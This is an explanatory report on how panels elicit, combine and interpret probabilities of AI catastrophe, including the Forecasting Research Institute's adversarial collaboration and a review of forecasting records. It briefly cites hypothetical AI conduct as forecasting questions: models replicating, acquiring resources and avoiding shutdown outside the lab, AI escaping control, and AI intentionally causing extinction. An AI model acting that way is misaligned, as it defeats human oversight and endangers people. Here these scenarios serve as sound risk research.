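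Neither set of answers deserves much trust. People who see a percentage box tend to think of whole numbers between 1 and 99, while the examples about lightning and presidents encourage them to think of odds in the millions. The organisers changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so the result doesn't show which change had the larger effect. A better experiment would use four groups to test percentages and "1 in X", each with and without examples.

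The format alone could plausibly have a large effect. Readers of health information tend to judge a risk written as "1 in 13" as higher than the same risk written with larger numbers. If "1 in 1,000" sounds alarming, someone who wants to say that extinction is very unlikely may keep adding zeros.

Superforecasters and experts are probably less susceptible to format effects than the public, because superforecasters are used to working with probabilities and most of the experts had views on these risks before the tournament. But the two groups' medians for AI extinction by 2100 differed only eightfold. A tenfold format effect among them would be larger than that difference, even though it would be much smaller than the effect in the public survey.

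Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that nobody had solved the problem of eliciting low probabilities, and the Forecasting Research Institute began a project to find and validate better methods. Anyone commissioning a panel has no proven format to adopt, but can take some reasonable precautions.

One option is to ask for every probability with the same denominator. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) suggests that expected frequencies may work better than percentages below 1%, but warns against comparing "1 in X" figures with different denominators, because a reader may think 1 in 700 is more likely than 1 in 500. Panellists could instead give a number of chances in 100,000. The median for catastrophe by 2030 would then be 10 for superforecasters and 350 for experts, which are easier to compare than 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 286. The survey software could also show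 each answer as a percentage and ask the panellist to confirm that both versions express what they mean.

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* makes two other suggestions. The first is to reverse the question, so that forecasters give the death toll they think has only a 1% or 0.1% chance of being reached, instead of a probability for a fixed number of deaths. This gives the regulator some idea of how bad the worst cases might be, which a single threshold doesn't.

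A second method is to break the event into stages, so that forecasters can estimate familiar probabilities instead of tiny ones. If a forecaster gives a 10% chance that a dangerous system escapes control, a 10% chance that it then gets the means to kill on a huge scale, and a 10% chance that nobody stops it in time, the overall probability is 0.1%. But the answer depends on how the organisers divide up the event. Adding a fourth stage at 50% would halve the result. Some panellists might also forget that each estimate should assume the earlier stages have already happened.

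Splitting an event into alternatives can have the opposite effect, because people often give the parts a higher total probability than the whole. For example, a panellist might put AI catastrophe at 1%, then separately give 0.6% each to misuse, loss of control and accidents. If these are defined so that they can't overlap, the total of 1.8% contradicts the first answer. It would be worth asking a random half of the panel about the whole event first and the other half about the parts. If the two halves' estimates differ by a factor of three, the panel's estimate is uncertain by at least that much, even without any disagreement about AI.

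### Combining five answers

Suppose five panellists give 0.01%, 0.1%, 0.5%, 5% and 30% as the probability of an AI catastrophe. The median of their answers is 0.5% and the mean is 7.1%.

A third method is the geometric mean of the odds, or "pooled odds". The odds of an event are p / (1 − p), so a 5% probability has odds of 0.0526. The organisers convert each answer to odds, multiply the five odds together, take the fifth root and convert the result back to a probability. Here the fifth root is 0.00647, which gives a probability of 0.64%.

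The mean of these answers is fourteen times their median, a larger difference than the one between the tournament's experts and superforecasters on catastrophe by 2050. The next table shows the effect of changing one answer at a time.

| Answers | Median | Pooled odds | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original five | 0.5% | 0.64% | 7.1% |
| 30% becomes 60% | 0.5% | 0.82% | 13.1% |
| 0.01% becomes 0.0001% | 0.5% | 0.26% | 7.1% |
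| 0.5% becomes 4% | 4% | 0.98% | 7.8% |

The median doesn't depend on how extreme the outer answers are, so a careless or dishonest panellist can't easily distort it. The Forecasting Research Institute found that taking the median of the tournament's shorter-run forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over individual forecasters. But when few people answer near the middle, one person's change of mind can multiply the median by eight, as the last row shows. The median of a panel of 100 would be less sensitive to one person's answer, unless the panel contained two camps with almost nobody between them.

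The mean is the most defensible way to combine the answers if the regulator thinks that one of the panellists is right but has no idea which. If each has a one-in-five chance of being right, the overall probability is the mean, exactly 7.1%. The mean also suits calculations of expected deaths, since a small chance that the most worried panellist is right may account for most of them. But the panellist who said 30% contributes 84% of the total, so the mean is close to that person's estimate divided by five. It barely changes if a sceptic says one in a million instead of one in 10,000.

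Pooled odds reflect that difference. If some event makes every panellist double their odds, the pooled odds also double, which isn't generally true of the odds that correspond to the mean. But sceptics can pull the result down a long way, and a single answer of zero makes it zero. *Variation in the extinction risk predictions*, which combined the tournament's answers in several ways, had to exclude the zeros. They made up between 3% and 6% of the answers to four questions about extinction, and superforecasters gave at least two-thirds of them. Leaving them out removes the most sceptical people and raises the estimate. Replacing them with a tiny number makes the estimate depend on the number the organisers pick, as the third row of the table suggests.

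All three methods give a figure between the lowest and highest answers, but the right figure sometimes lies outside that range. If two panellists both start at 1% and each finds a separate piece of evidence that multiplies the odds of catastrophe by ten, each will report about 9%. Someone with both pieces of evidence would multiply the odds by 100 and report about 50%. For this reason, statisticians sometimes push a combined forecast further from the starting point. Doing so here would be risky, because panellists who have read the same developers' reports may be counting the same evidence.

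The best way to combine answers depends on the purpose. For tracking a panel over time, the median is probably the best choice, because it is easy to explain and one new member with extreme views can't shift it much. A regulator calculating expected harm needs the mean. Pooled odds are a useful check when answers span several factors of ten. The organisers should announce the headline method before they see the answers, since otherwise they could report "one in 200" or "one in 14", whichever they preferred.

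### Weighting panellists by performance

All of these methods treat the panellists equally. In the 1991 book *Experts in Uncertainty*, Roger Cooke described a way to give more weight to those who judge their own uncertainty well. The organisers ask each panellist calibration questions whose answers the organisers know, or will soon know, but the panellists don't. For each question, the panellist gives a 5th percentile, a median and a 95th percentile. The organisers of an AI panel might ask how much money cybercrime victims reported losing last year, if the figure is about to be published.

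If someone is well calibrated, about 5% of the true values should fall below their 5th percentiles, 45% between those and their medians, 45% between their medians and their 95th percentiles, and 5% above. Cooke's calibration score is the probability of seeing a mismatch at least as large as the observed one if the person were calibrated. A second score rewards narrow ranges, because anyone can capture the true value by giving a range as wide as $1 to $1 trillion. Each person's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if their calibration score falls below a cut-off.

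For example, with 20 questions the ideal pattern is 1, 9, 9 and 1. A slightly overconfident panellist with a pattern of 2, 8, 8 and 2 gets a calibration score of about 0.62. One whose ranges are much too narrow, with a pattern of 5, 5, 5 and 5, gets about 0.0001. If their ranges were equally wide, the first panellist would have more than 4,000 times the weight of the second.

The method is deliberately this severe, so that confident people with poor judgement lose their influence. But it can make a large panel's result depend on very few members. Suppose that, of the five panellists, only those who said 0.1% and 5% kept any weight, with 70% and 30% respectively. The weighted mean would be about 1.6%. If a few calibration questions had gone differently and the weights were reversed, it would be 3.5%.

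The more serious difficulty is that the calibration questions may not test the right skill. Twenty questions can be enough to check whether someone's 5% forecasts are well calibrated, but checking their 0.1% forecasts would take thousands. Accuracy on the tournament's shorter-run questions was also uncorrelated with beliefs about existential risk. If that holds for other panels, weighting by short-run accuracy won't move the estimate in any consistent direction, and it will make the estimate noisier by discarding most of the answers. Organisers should still include calibration questions and publish the weighted estimate next to the unweighted one. If the two are far apart, readers will want to know which panellists caused the difference.

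### What to publish

The most useful thing to publish is the full list of individual answers, without names but with each person's group and any stake in a developer or safety organisation. Readers can then combine the answers using whichever method they prefer. If organisers worry that members of a small panel could be identified, they can publish the answers and the personal details in separate lists.

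Most officials will read only the summary, so it should give the spread next to the headline figure. For the five panellists above, it could include the median (0.5%), the pooled-odds estimate (0.64%) and the mean (7.1%), and note that two of the five gave more than 1% and one gave more than 10%. It should also show how much the median might change with different panellists. If these five were a random sample from a larger population, a 94% confidence interval for that population's median would run from the lowest answer, 0.01%, to the highest, 30%.

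For questions about quantities, such as deaths or financial losses, the organisers should publish panellists' ranges as well as their central estimates. Murphy and colleagues found that roughly half of the total variation in LEAP's forecasts came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty, so a chart showing only the experts' medians would leave out about half of the variation.

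The technical notes should include the answer format with any examples the panellists saw, what people were paid for, how many answered zero, and how the organisers handled those zeros. They should also include the panellists' first answers, given before they saw anyone else's. If the answers start out spread between 0.01% and 30% and end up near 1%, the panellists may have learned from the discussion or may just have grown tired of arguing. Their written reasons are the best evidence of which happened.

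## Finding out why the groups disagree

In 2022, the median probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 was roughly 0.4% among superforecasters and 3% among experts. A commissioner who averages the two gets 1.7%, which may be a figure nobody on the panel believes. If the experts know something the superforecasters have missed, the commissioner should share it and ask again. If the groups understood the question differently, the commissioner should rewrite the question. If they know the same facts but start from different assumptions about how the world works, more discussion probably won't help, and the commissioner has to decide how much to trust each group's assumptions.

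The tournament's debates hardly changed anyone's opinion, which critics blamed on low effort and weak advocates. The Forecasting Research Institute tested that explanation in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents try to describe each other's views fairly and agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds.

### The adversarial collaboration

For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 22 people who strongly disagreed. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts, all of whom had put the probability of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject, and the organisers expected them to give more than 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, suggested some of the concerned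 participants. Because the organisers chose people for their opinions, the gap between the groups can't show how far experts and superforecasters disagree in general.

The question was whether AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. This meant human extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

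Over eight weeks, the median sceptic worked on the project for 80 hours and the median member of the concerned group for 31. The sceptics read a series of essays on why AI might be dangerous, and most of them attended three question sessions with specialists. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side.

The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six members of the concerned group lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed the change to the attention that governments and the public had begun to give AI risk. At the end, the most worried sceptic gave 2% and the least worried member of the concerned group gave 2.4%.

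Rosenberg and colleagues doubt that misunderstanding was the main problem, because both sides could list the other's main arguments. But a commenter under the Forecasting Research Institute's summary pointed out that the sceptics' account of the concerned group's position left out its first argument, that many things must go right for humanity to survive. The sceptics may have understood each argument and still missed the assumption behind them.

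The strict definition of catastrophe explains some of the gap. When the organisers asked instead about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period, the sceptics' median rose to 1% and the concerned group's to 32%. The ratio between the medians fell from about 170 to 32, which is still large.

### Value of information

The participants spent much of their time looking for cruxes, which are questions with near-term answers that would change someone's estimate of the long-term risk. Together with the organisers, they came up with about 250. The organisers turned the most promising into 33 questions that took people about ten minutes each to answer and four that took about an hour.

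Rosenberg and colleagues ranked these questions by "value of information", or how much a person expects the answer to improve the logarithmic score of their forecast of the long-term risk.

For example, someone puts the risk of catastrophe at 10%. They think a certain question has a 20% chance of being answered yes, which would raise their estimate to 30%. A no would lower it to 5%. (The two must average out to the original estimate, and 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% is indeed 10%.) Their expected logarithmic scores are:

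- without the answer: 0.1 ln 0.1 + 0.9 ln 0.9 = −0.325
- after a yes: 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.7 ln 0.7 = −0.611
- after a no: 0.05 ln 0.05 + 0.95 ln 0.95 = −0.199

They expect to score 0.2 × (−0.611) + 0.8 × (−0.199) = −0.281 after learning the answer. This is an improvement of 0.044 over their current −0.325, and that improvement is the question's value of information. Knowing for certain whether the catastrophe would happen would raise the score to zero, an improvement of 0.325. The question is therefore worth about 14% of the maximum.

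An alarming event can have very little value by this measure. If the same person sees a one-in-a-thousand chance of an event that would raise their estimate to 90%, asking whether it will happen has only about 0.5% of the maximum value. Rosenberg and colleagues call such events "red flags". A regulator should still watch for them, but will probably learn almost nothing if they don't happen.

### How much of the gap a crux could close

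The question that most reduced disagreement between the two sides was whether METR, or a similar group, would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can plan their own replication, acquire resources and avoid being switched off outside the laboratory. It was the best crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant.

Even so, for the median pair the answer would remove only about 5% of the disagreement, or roughly one percentage point out of 23. The sceptic in that pair, called Blake in the report, put the risk at 0.2%, and Yael, the concerned participant, put it at 22.9%. A yes would move them further apart, because Yael would go up to 30.5% and Blake only to 0.22%. A no would bring Yael down to 19.4%. Both think no is more likely, so on balance they expect to end up slightly closer.

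The sceptics were so confident that they could not have expected the answer to any near-term question to change their estimates much. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can see at most a 10% chance of an answer that would raise it to 1%, because a 10% chance of a 1% risk already accounts for the full 0.1%.

The two groups also expected to learn from different evidence. The concerned group would learn most from developments in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. The sceptics would learn more from new lethal technologies, or from an AI interfering in an election on its own initiative. Six questions had no value for the median person in either group, so their answers wouldn't help to settle this argument. They included whether American economic growth would average 4% a year and whether the government would require testing before a model's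 release.

These rankings are unstable. The organisers twice asked how likely existential catastrophe would be if AI caused two disasters, the second larger than the first. After ten minutes' thought, the concerned group's median answer was 37%, higher than its estimate without any disasters. After about an hour, the median was 17%, lower than that estimate. Individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%. Some people presumably thought that a disaster would frighten governments into acting, and ten minutes may not have been long enough for everyone to think of this.

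### Finding better questions with conditional trees

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tried to find cruxes more systematically. They interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Interviewees gave their probability of extinction caused by AI by 2100, then named events, usually for three successive dates, that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would substantially change that probability. The answers form a tree in which each branch shows how the risk would change if an event happened.

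The team turned these events into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters (one lacked the official title but had a comparable record) estimated how likely each event was and how it would change their view of the risk. The researchers then compared 13 of the questions with ten of the most popular AI questions on two public forecasting platforms. Among questions with answers due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the platform questions.

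The top question, about AI causing large-scale deaths and a weak response to them, scored 6.3% of the maximum. Another, which scored 3.6%, was whether AI systems would shut many people out of ordinary life by 2030, for instance by freezing the assets of at least 1% of a country's population for over a year. The best platform question scored 0.28%.

The comparison set a fairly low bar, because people on forecasting platforms choose questions that interest them and may not care about extinction. "Informative" here also means informative to eight rather sceptical superforecasters, who often gave snap judgements. Still, the method shows that popularity is a poor guide for anyone choosing indicators to monitor. The method also takes a lot of time, so McCaslin and colleagues suggest shorter interviews that each produce only one or two finished questions.

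### What the two groups agreed about

Rosenberg and colleagues found much more agreement over longer periods. At a participant's suggestion, they asked about a wider set of bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years: extinction, the loss of half the population, or a fall in average well-being to below 4 on a ten-point scale. The medians were:

| Period | Concerned group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
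| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Whole period | 40% | 30% |

80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) takes this to mean that even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe within a thousand years. That is fair, but the list includes widespread misery that kills nobody, and there is no evidence that anyone can forecast the year 2900. The sceptics' figures for the three periods also add up to nearly 40%, not 30%. Medians don't have to add up, but the groups agree less closely than the last row suggests.

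The sceptics do see some danger in AI. Several called their own estimates worryingly high, and one said that policy should be the same whether the chance of 60% of humanity dying was 1% or 25%. The two groups may therefore support similar precautions even though their estimates are far apart.

In the same survey, the groups disagreed most about the chance of an AI intentionally causing extinction by 2100. The concerned group's median was 12% and the sceptics' was 0.02%, a ratio of 600. For extinction through people misusing AI, the medians were 0.5% and 0.03%, a ratio of about 17. Most of the dispute is about whether AI systems will acquire dangerous aims of their own and be able to carry them out.

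### Testing the explanations

The groups disagree partly because they have different expectations of AI progress. Both thought it very likely that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among the sceptics and 88% in the concerned group. But the concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics' median date was 2450. Sceptics thought that some important tasks would still need people, that robots would lag behind software, and that businesses would be slow to adopt new systems.

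Different expectations about the speed of progress can't be the whole explanation, because the groups still disagreed about the risk when they assumed that progress would be fast. Assuming that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, the concerned group gave a 26% risk of existential catastrophe and the sceptics gave 0.5%. Ten participants thought such growth would mean a higher risk, while eight thought it would mean a lower one, since an economy growing that fast might show that people had learned to control powerful AI.

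Disagreement over **base rates and the burden of proof** fits the evidence better. Sceptics usually started from how slowly the world changes and how long humanity has survived, while the concerned group started from the species that died out after humans arrived, such as large mammals on most continents. Both are base rates, and we can't determine statistically which one is right for AI.

A forecaster's estimate also depends on whether they start by listing what must go wrong for extinction or what must go right for survival. Someone who thinks extinction requires four failures in a row, each with a 20% chance, will put the risk at 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. Someone who thinks survival requires four successes, each with a 90% chance, will put the chance of survival at 0.9⁴, or 66%, which leaves a 34% risk. These figures are invented, but the gap between them is close to the real one. Two people could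 debate every step for weeks without noticing that they had started from different lists.

Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary disagreed about which side has the burden of proof. One suggested that sceptics can point to history, while anyone who predicts a break with history needs a theory of why it will happen. The concerned group's long chains of reasoning might then come from the position they had to defend rather than a general fondness for theory. Another reader accepted this but replied that long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that good forecasters' rejection of the concerned group's argument is strong evidence against it. Their rejection may be weaker evidence than this reader claimed, because sceptics who distrust all such arguments would have rejected a sound one too.

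The economist Matt Clancy attributes the disagreement to **unequal feedback**. Forecasters regularly find out when they were wrong, whereas experts on catastrophe seldom do, so an expert could exaggerate a risk for an entire career without the mistake being exposed. This is a good reason to be wary of the experts' numbers.

But several of the concerned participants also had strong public records on short-run questions, so being corrected by events doesn't always make people sceptical. Superforecasters also get most of their feedback on near-term questions. In the competition Good Judgment used to compare them with other forecasters, the average question was open for 214 days. Over such short periods, predicting little change is usually right. Someone who has learned this may apply it to a technology for which it is wrong, and no feedback will arrive in time to correct them.

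**Group loyalty** could explain why the most informative question for each side, among those due to be answered by 2030, was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The sceptics would learn most if superforecasters became more worried. The concerned group would learn most if at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their estimates, which would make no difference to the median sceptic.

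Rosenberg and colleagues think participants weren't planning to follow the crowd. If people whose judgement you trust change their minds, they have probably seen something important. The results can't distinguish this reasoning from loyalty, though, and people may find it hard to separate the two even in themselves. One commenter thought the concerned group had more at stake because, if they are right, their work is among the most important in history, whereas superforecasters would lose little by moving from 0.1% to 2%.

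Adversarial collaborators fairly often fail to converge. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34% of scholars who had taken part in such projects said that they or their opponents had changed their beliefs. About 24% said nobody had, and the rest said it was complicated. Some of those scholars had run new studies together, whereas the participants in the AI project mostly had only each other's arguments to consider.

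The sceptics lacked some **technical knowledge**, and some admitted that questions about computing hardware were far outside their field. But two of them were already domain experts, and the sceptics' forecasts had barely changed after a median of 80 hours' work with specialists available to answer questions. Reading more public arguments would probably not have changed their forecasts much.

Evidence from the models themselves might. The median sceptic said that if METR or a similar group found the dangerous abilities described above, they would raise their estimate tenfold, to 1%. The sceptics doubted theory but said that demonstrations would move them. Demonstrations are exactly what a panel without model access lacks, so its sceptical members may be giving low numbers partly because nobody has shown them the relevant tests. (The tests could equally be reassuring, in which case the concerned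 members would be the ones to move.)

A commissioner can look for these causes in its own panel's written reasons. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper about AI debates on a popular podcast, sorts the premises behind people's opinions into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. This helps because organisers can fix disagreements about definitions, and research can settle some factual ones. If what remains is mostly a difference in starting assumptions, the commissioner can still combine 0.4% and 3%, but the weights will be its own judgement. Giving the experts' approach a one-in-four chance of being right gives a combined estimate of about 1%. The commissioner should publish that weight beside the two original figures, so that readers who disagree can substitute their own.

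### The cruxes in late 2026

Most of the 2023 cruxes have deadlines in 2030. The table gives each group's median probability that a crux will resolve yes, and its median estimates of the risk of existential catastrophe if it does and if it doesn't. Each figure is a separate median, so the figures in a row may not be perfectly consistent with each other.

| Will this happen by 2030? | Group | Chance of yes | Risk if yes | Risk if no | Late 2026 |
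|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI solves one of a list of famous mathematical problems | Concerned | 10% | 20% | 24% | Yes |
| | Sceptics | 20% | 0.12% | 0.10% | |
| METR or a similar group finds that models can replicate, acquire resources and avoid being switched off | Concerned | 25% | 25% | 23% | Open |
| | Sceptics | 1% | 1% | 0.10% | |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates | Concerned | 20% | 6% | 32% | Open |
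| | Sceptics | 3% | 0.10% | 0.10% | |
| Corporate investment in AI falls to a quarter of its 2021 level | Concerned | 12% | 10% | 26% | Less likely |
| | Sceptics | 5% | 0.05% | 0.11% | |
| The tournament's median superforecaster gives at least 5% | Concerned | 30% | 28% | 17% | Open |
| | Sceptics | 5% | 1% | 0.02% | |

The mathematical question was settled in November 2026, when AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the problems on the list. The formal ruling belongs to a panel of Open Philanthropy researchers, who must agree that AI supplied the key pieces. The sceptics had thought a yes more likely than the concerned group had. The result should make almost no difference to the dispute, because both groups said in 2023 that a yes would barely change their estimates. They might react differently now that it has happened, since they had only about ten minutes to imagine it then.

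METR's question remains open. In October 2026, METR's reviewers agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. They probably would not have written that about models that could survive on their own outside the laboratory. People may argue about the eventual answer because the conditions can be read in a weaker or a stronger way, as a commenter pointed out under another copy of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary. On the stronger reading, a model would have to do work that would normally take a team of engineers, because frontier models need specialised hardware.

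The investment boom has made a fall in investment to a quarter of its 2021 level look much less likely, which slightly favours higher estimates in both groups. Neel Nanda, one of the five alignment researchers, still gives a risk of at least 10%. The organisers would need a record of Nanda's 2023 estimate to tell whether the risk Nanda gives now is half of what it was then.

An organiser could ask the superforecasters the tournament's original question again now, in a short survey, rather than waiting until 2030. If their median has reached 5%, the sceptics' own answers imply that the sceptics should raise their estimates about tenfold.

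## Checking a panel's record

By mid-2025, 38 of the questions from the 2022 tournament had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute counts 172 questions in all, presumably because it treats each date as a separate question. The 38 covered AI, renewable energy, carbon capture, bioweapons and nuclear weapons. They show how well the participants forecast the next two or three years. None was about a global catastrophe, since nobody can score those forecasts in time to use them.

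### Both groups underestimated AI

Three of the AI questions were about the best score on a standard test: MATH (contest problems), MMLU (multiple-choice exams up to postgraduate level) and QuALITY (comprehension of long texts). Another was about when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to each actual outcome.

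| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The four outcomes probably all reflect one surprise, that language models improved much faster than people expected. If so, the evidence favours the experts by only about two and a half to one. If the outcomes were unrelated, we could multiply the ratios between the columns, and the evidence would favour the experts by about 65 to one.

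Experts may also just expect more of new technology in general. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The median expert had forecast $3.50 and the median superforecaster $4.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, against forecasts of 0.60 million from experts and 0.32 million from superforecasters. Technological optimism made forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate, although the experts on the two subjects were probably mostly different people.

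Across all subjects, the groups in the tournament were about equally accurate. The best and worst groups differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which isn't statistically significant. Educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

Individual participants failed to beat two rules that require no judgement. One is to assume that nothing will change, and the other is to continue the current trend. The median forecast did better than individuals, and there is weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but it didn't beat the trend rule. The questions favoured these rules, because many were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The no-change rule would have done very badly on the AI benchmarks.

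Forecasters had also underestimated AI progress before the tournament. In 2021 the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of AI scores on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks. A year later, the actual scores were at the far upper end of what the forecasters had thought possible. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) admits that he also underestimated progress. By the second year, machine-learning researchers had become better calibrated, but superforecasters' predictions were still too low, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026).

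### Accuracy and beliefs about long-run risk

A regulator would like to use accuracy on the short-run questions to decide whose long-run estimates to believe. The institute tried this by dividing participants into four equal groups by accuracy and comparing the groups' estimates of the risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and the risk estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

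So a regulator can't defend the superforecasters' 0.38% for AI extinction against the AI experts' 3% by saying that superforecasters are more accurate. They were no more accurate than the experts in this tournament, and the more accurate participants didn't lean towards either figure. The result also doesn't support dismissing the sceptics for failing to predict that AI would win Olympiad gold.

It doesn't show that forecasting skill is irrelevant to long-run questions. A score based on a few dozen questions is partly skill and partly luck, and luck hides any real relationship:

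observed correlation = true correlation × √(share of the variation in scores that is due to skill)

If skill accounts for a quarter of the variation and the true correlation between skill and lower risk estimates is 0.3, the observed correlation would be about 0.15. With 110 people, roughly the number who stayed to the end of the tournament, the margin of error is about 0.19 either way. A study of this size could therefore easily miss a relationship that a regulator would care about.

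Even 38 questions may overstate the evidence, because many participants answered only some of them and surprises on related questions tend to occur together. If the correlation between surprises were 0.1, the formula for panellists with correlated errors implies that the 38 questions would provide only as much evidence as about eight unrelated ones. Everyone in the comparison was also a fairly good forecaster by the public's standards, which makes the effect of skill harder to detect.

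The questions due in 2030 will help a little. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1%, and experts put it at 9%.

### LEAP's forecasts so far

Several of LEAP's newer forecasts can already be compared with events. In August and September 2025, the panel forecast whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports the experts' median forecasts as 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. For 2030, superforecasters gave 20.5% and experts 20.4%.

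On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented an AI-generated solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, showing that the standard equations for fluid motion can break down. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of computer-checkable code, and independent mathematicians had verified every step by the next day (Kai Williams, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). AI had solved two Millennium problems within 15 months of a survey whose respondents gave it a 20% chance of solving one by 2030.

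The panel's question has stricter terms than its natural reading suggests, as Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP, explains in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. A problem counts as solved only when the Clay Institute recognizes the solution. The institute's rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians. Five specialists must also agree that AI's contribution was original, important and probably impossible without AI.

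The answer for 2027 will therefore be no, and Mayland, who noticed the two-year rule and gave 2%, will score better than the median expert. The answer for 2030 could still be yes if a journal publishes one of the proofs in 2027 and the institute accepts it in 2029, but the only earlier prize came more than seven years after publication.

If the 2030 question resolves no, forecasters who gave low probabilities will score well whether or not their reasoning was sound. Some correctly pointed to the prize rules. Others thought that current AI systems couldn't produce the necessary ideas, which was wrong regardless of what the Clay Institute decides. The scores alone won't show which reasoning a forecaster used, so it helps that LEAP also collects written reasons.

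The panel did worse on computer programming. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best score on the hard problems of a coding benchmark, LiveCodeBench Pro, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that GPT-5.2 had solved five of 15 problems, and that earlier models had already solved three of those five. A score based on so few problems can jump by luck, but GPT-5.2 still reached the level forecast for 2030 within weeks.

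In the eighth wave, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the panel forecast METR's "time horizon" for AI models. This is the length of software task, measured by the time a skilled person needs, that a model can complete at a given success rate. When the survey opened, the longest horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

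The Forecasting Research Institute also asked when a model would complete eight-hour tasks at the same 80% success rate. The median forecasts were 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, published on 20 November 2026, METR estimated that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models could do tasks of up to 27 hours. The 27-hour figure is for 50% success on a newer and harder set of tasks, so it doesn't show whether a model has reached eight hours at 80%. But if the 80% horizon has doubled at the same rate since May, it passed eight hours around the start of October. Even at half that speed, it would reach eight hours in early 2027, about a year before the superforecasters' date and three years before the experts'.

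Superforecasters were ahead of experts on that question. They have also raised their expectations of AI's impact more since LEAP began. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both the first and eighth waves, the average expected impact of AI by 2040 rose by 0.39 points among superforecasters and 0.20 among experts, on a ten-point scale where electricity is 8 and agriculture 9. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters had expected advanced AI 14 years later than experts did. In LEAP's eighth wave, their median date for artificial general intelligence was 2047, three years earlier than the experts'. The definitions differ, but the assumption that superforecasters expect slower AI progress than experts is out of date.

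### Other forecasters' records

Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares several groups' forecasts with 18 months of events. Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress most, that AI experts did somewhat better, and that the leaders of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic. Developments the leaders expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

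The largest error was in mathematics. In a survey from December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a problem of Millennium Prize difficulty. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems with known answers, Todd expected AI to score 32% by the end of 2026, a higher forecast than most of the panel's, but AI had reached 94% by September. Revenue also grew faster than superforecasters expected. They thought OpenAI and Anthropic would together be earning at a rate of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the companies had reached $100 billion by July.

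Todd's article is an informal check of accuracy. Todd chose the comparisons, was one of the forecasters, and had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of artificial general intelligence by 2030. LEAP's results only partly support the ranking, since superforecasters matched the experts on the Millennium question and were ahead of them on time horizons. But the article is more credible because Todd also reports personal misses, and the choice of questions can't fully explain errors this large.

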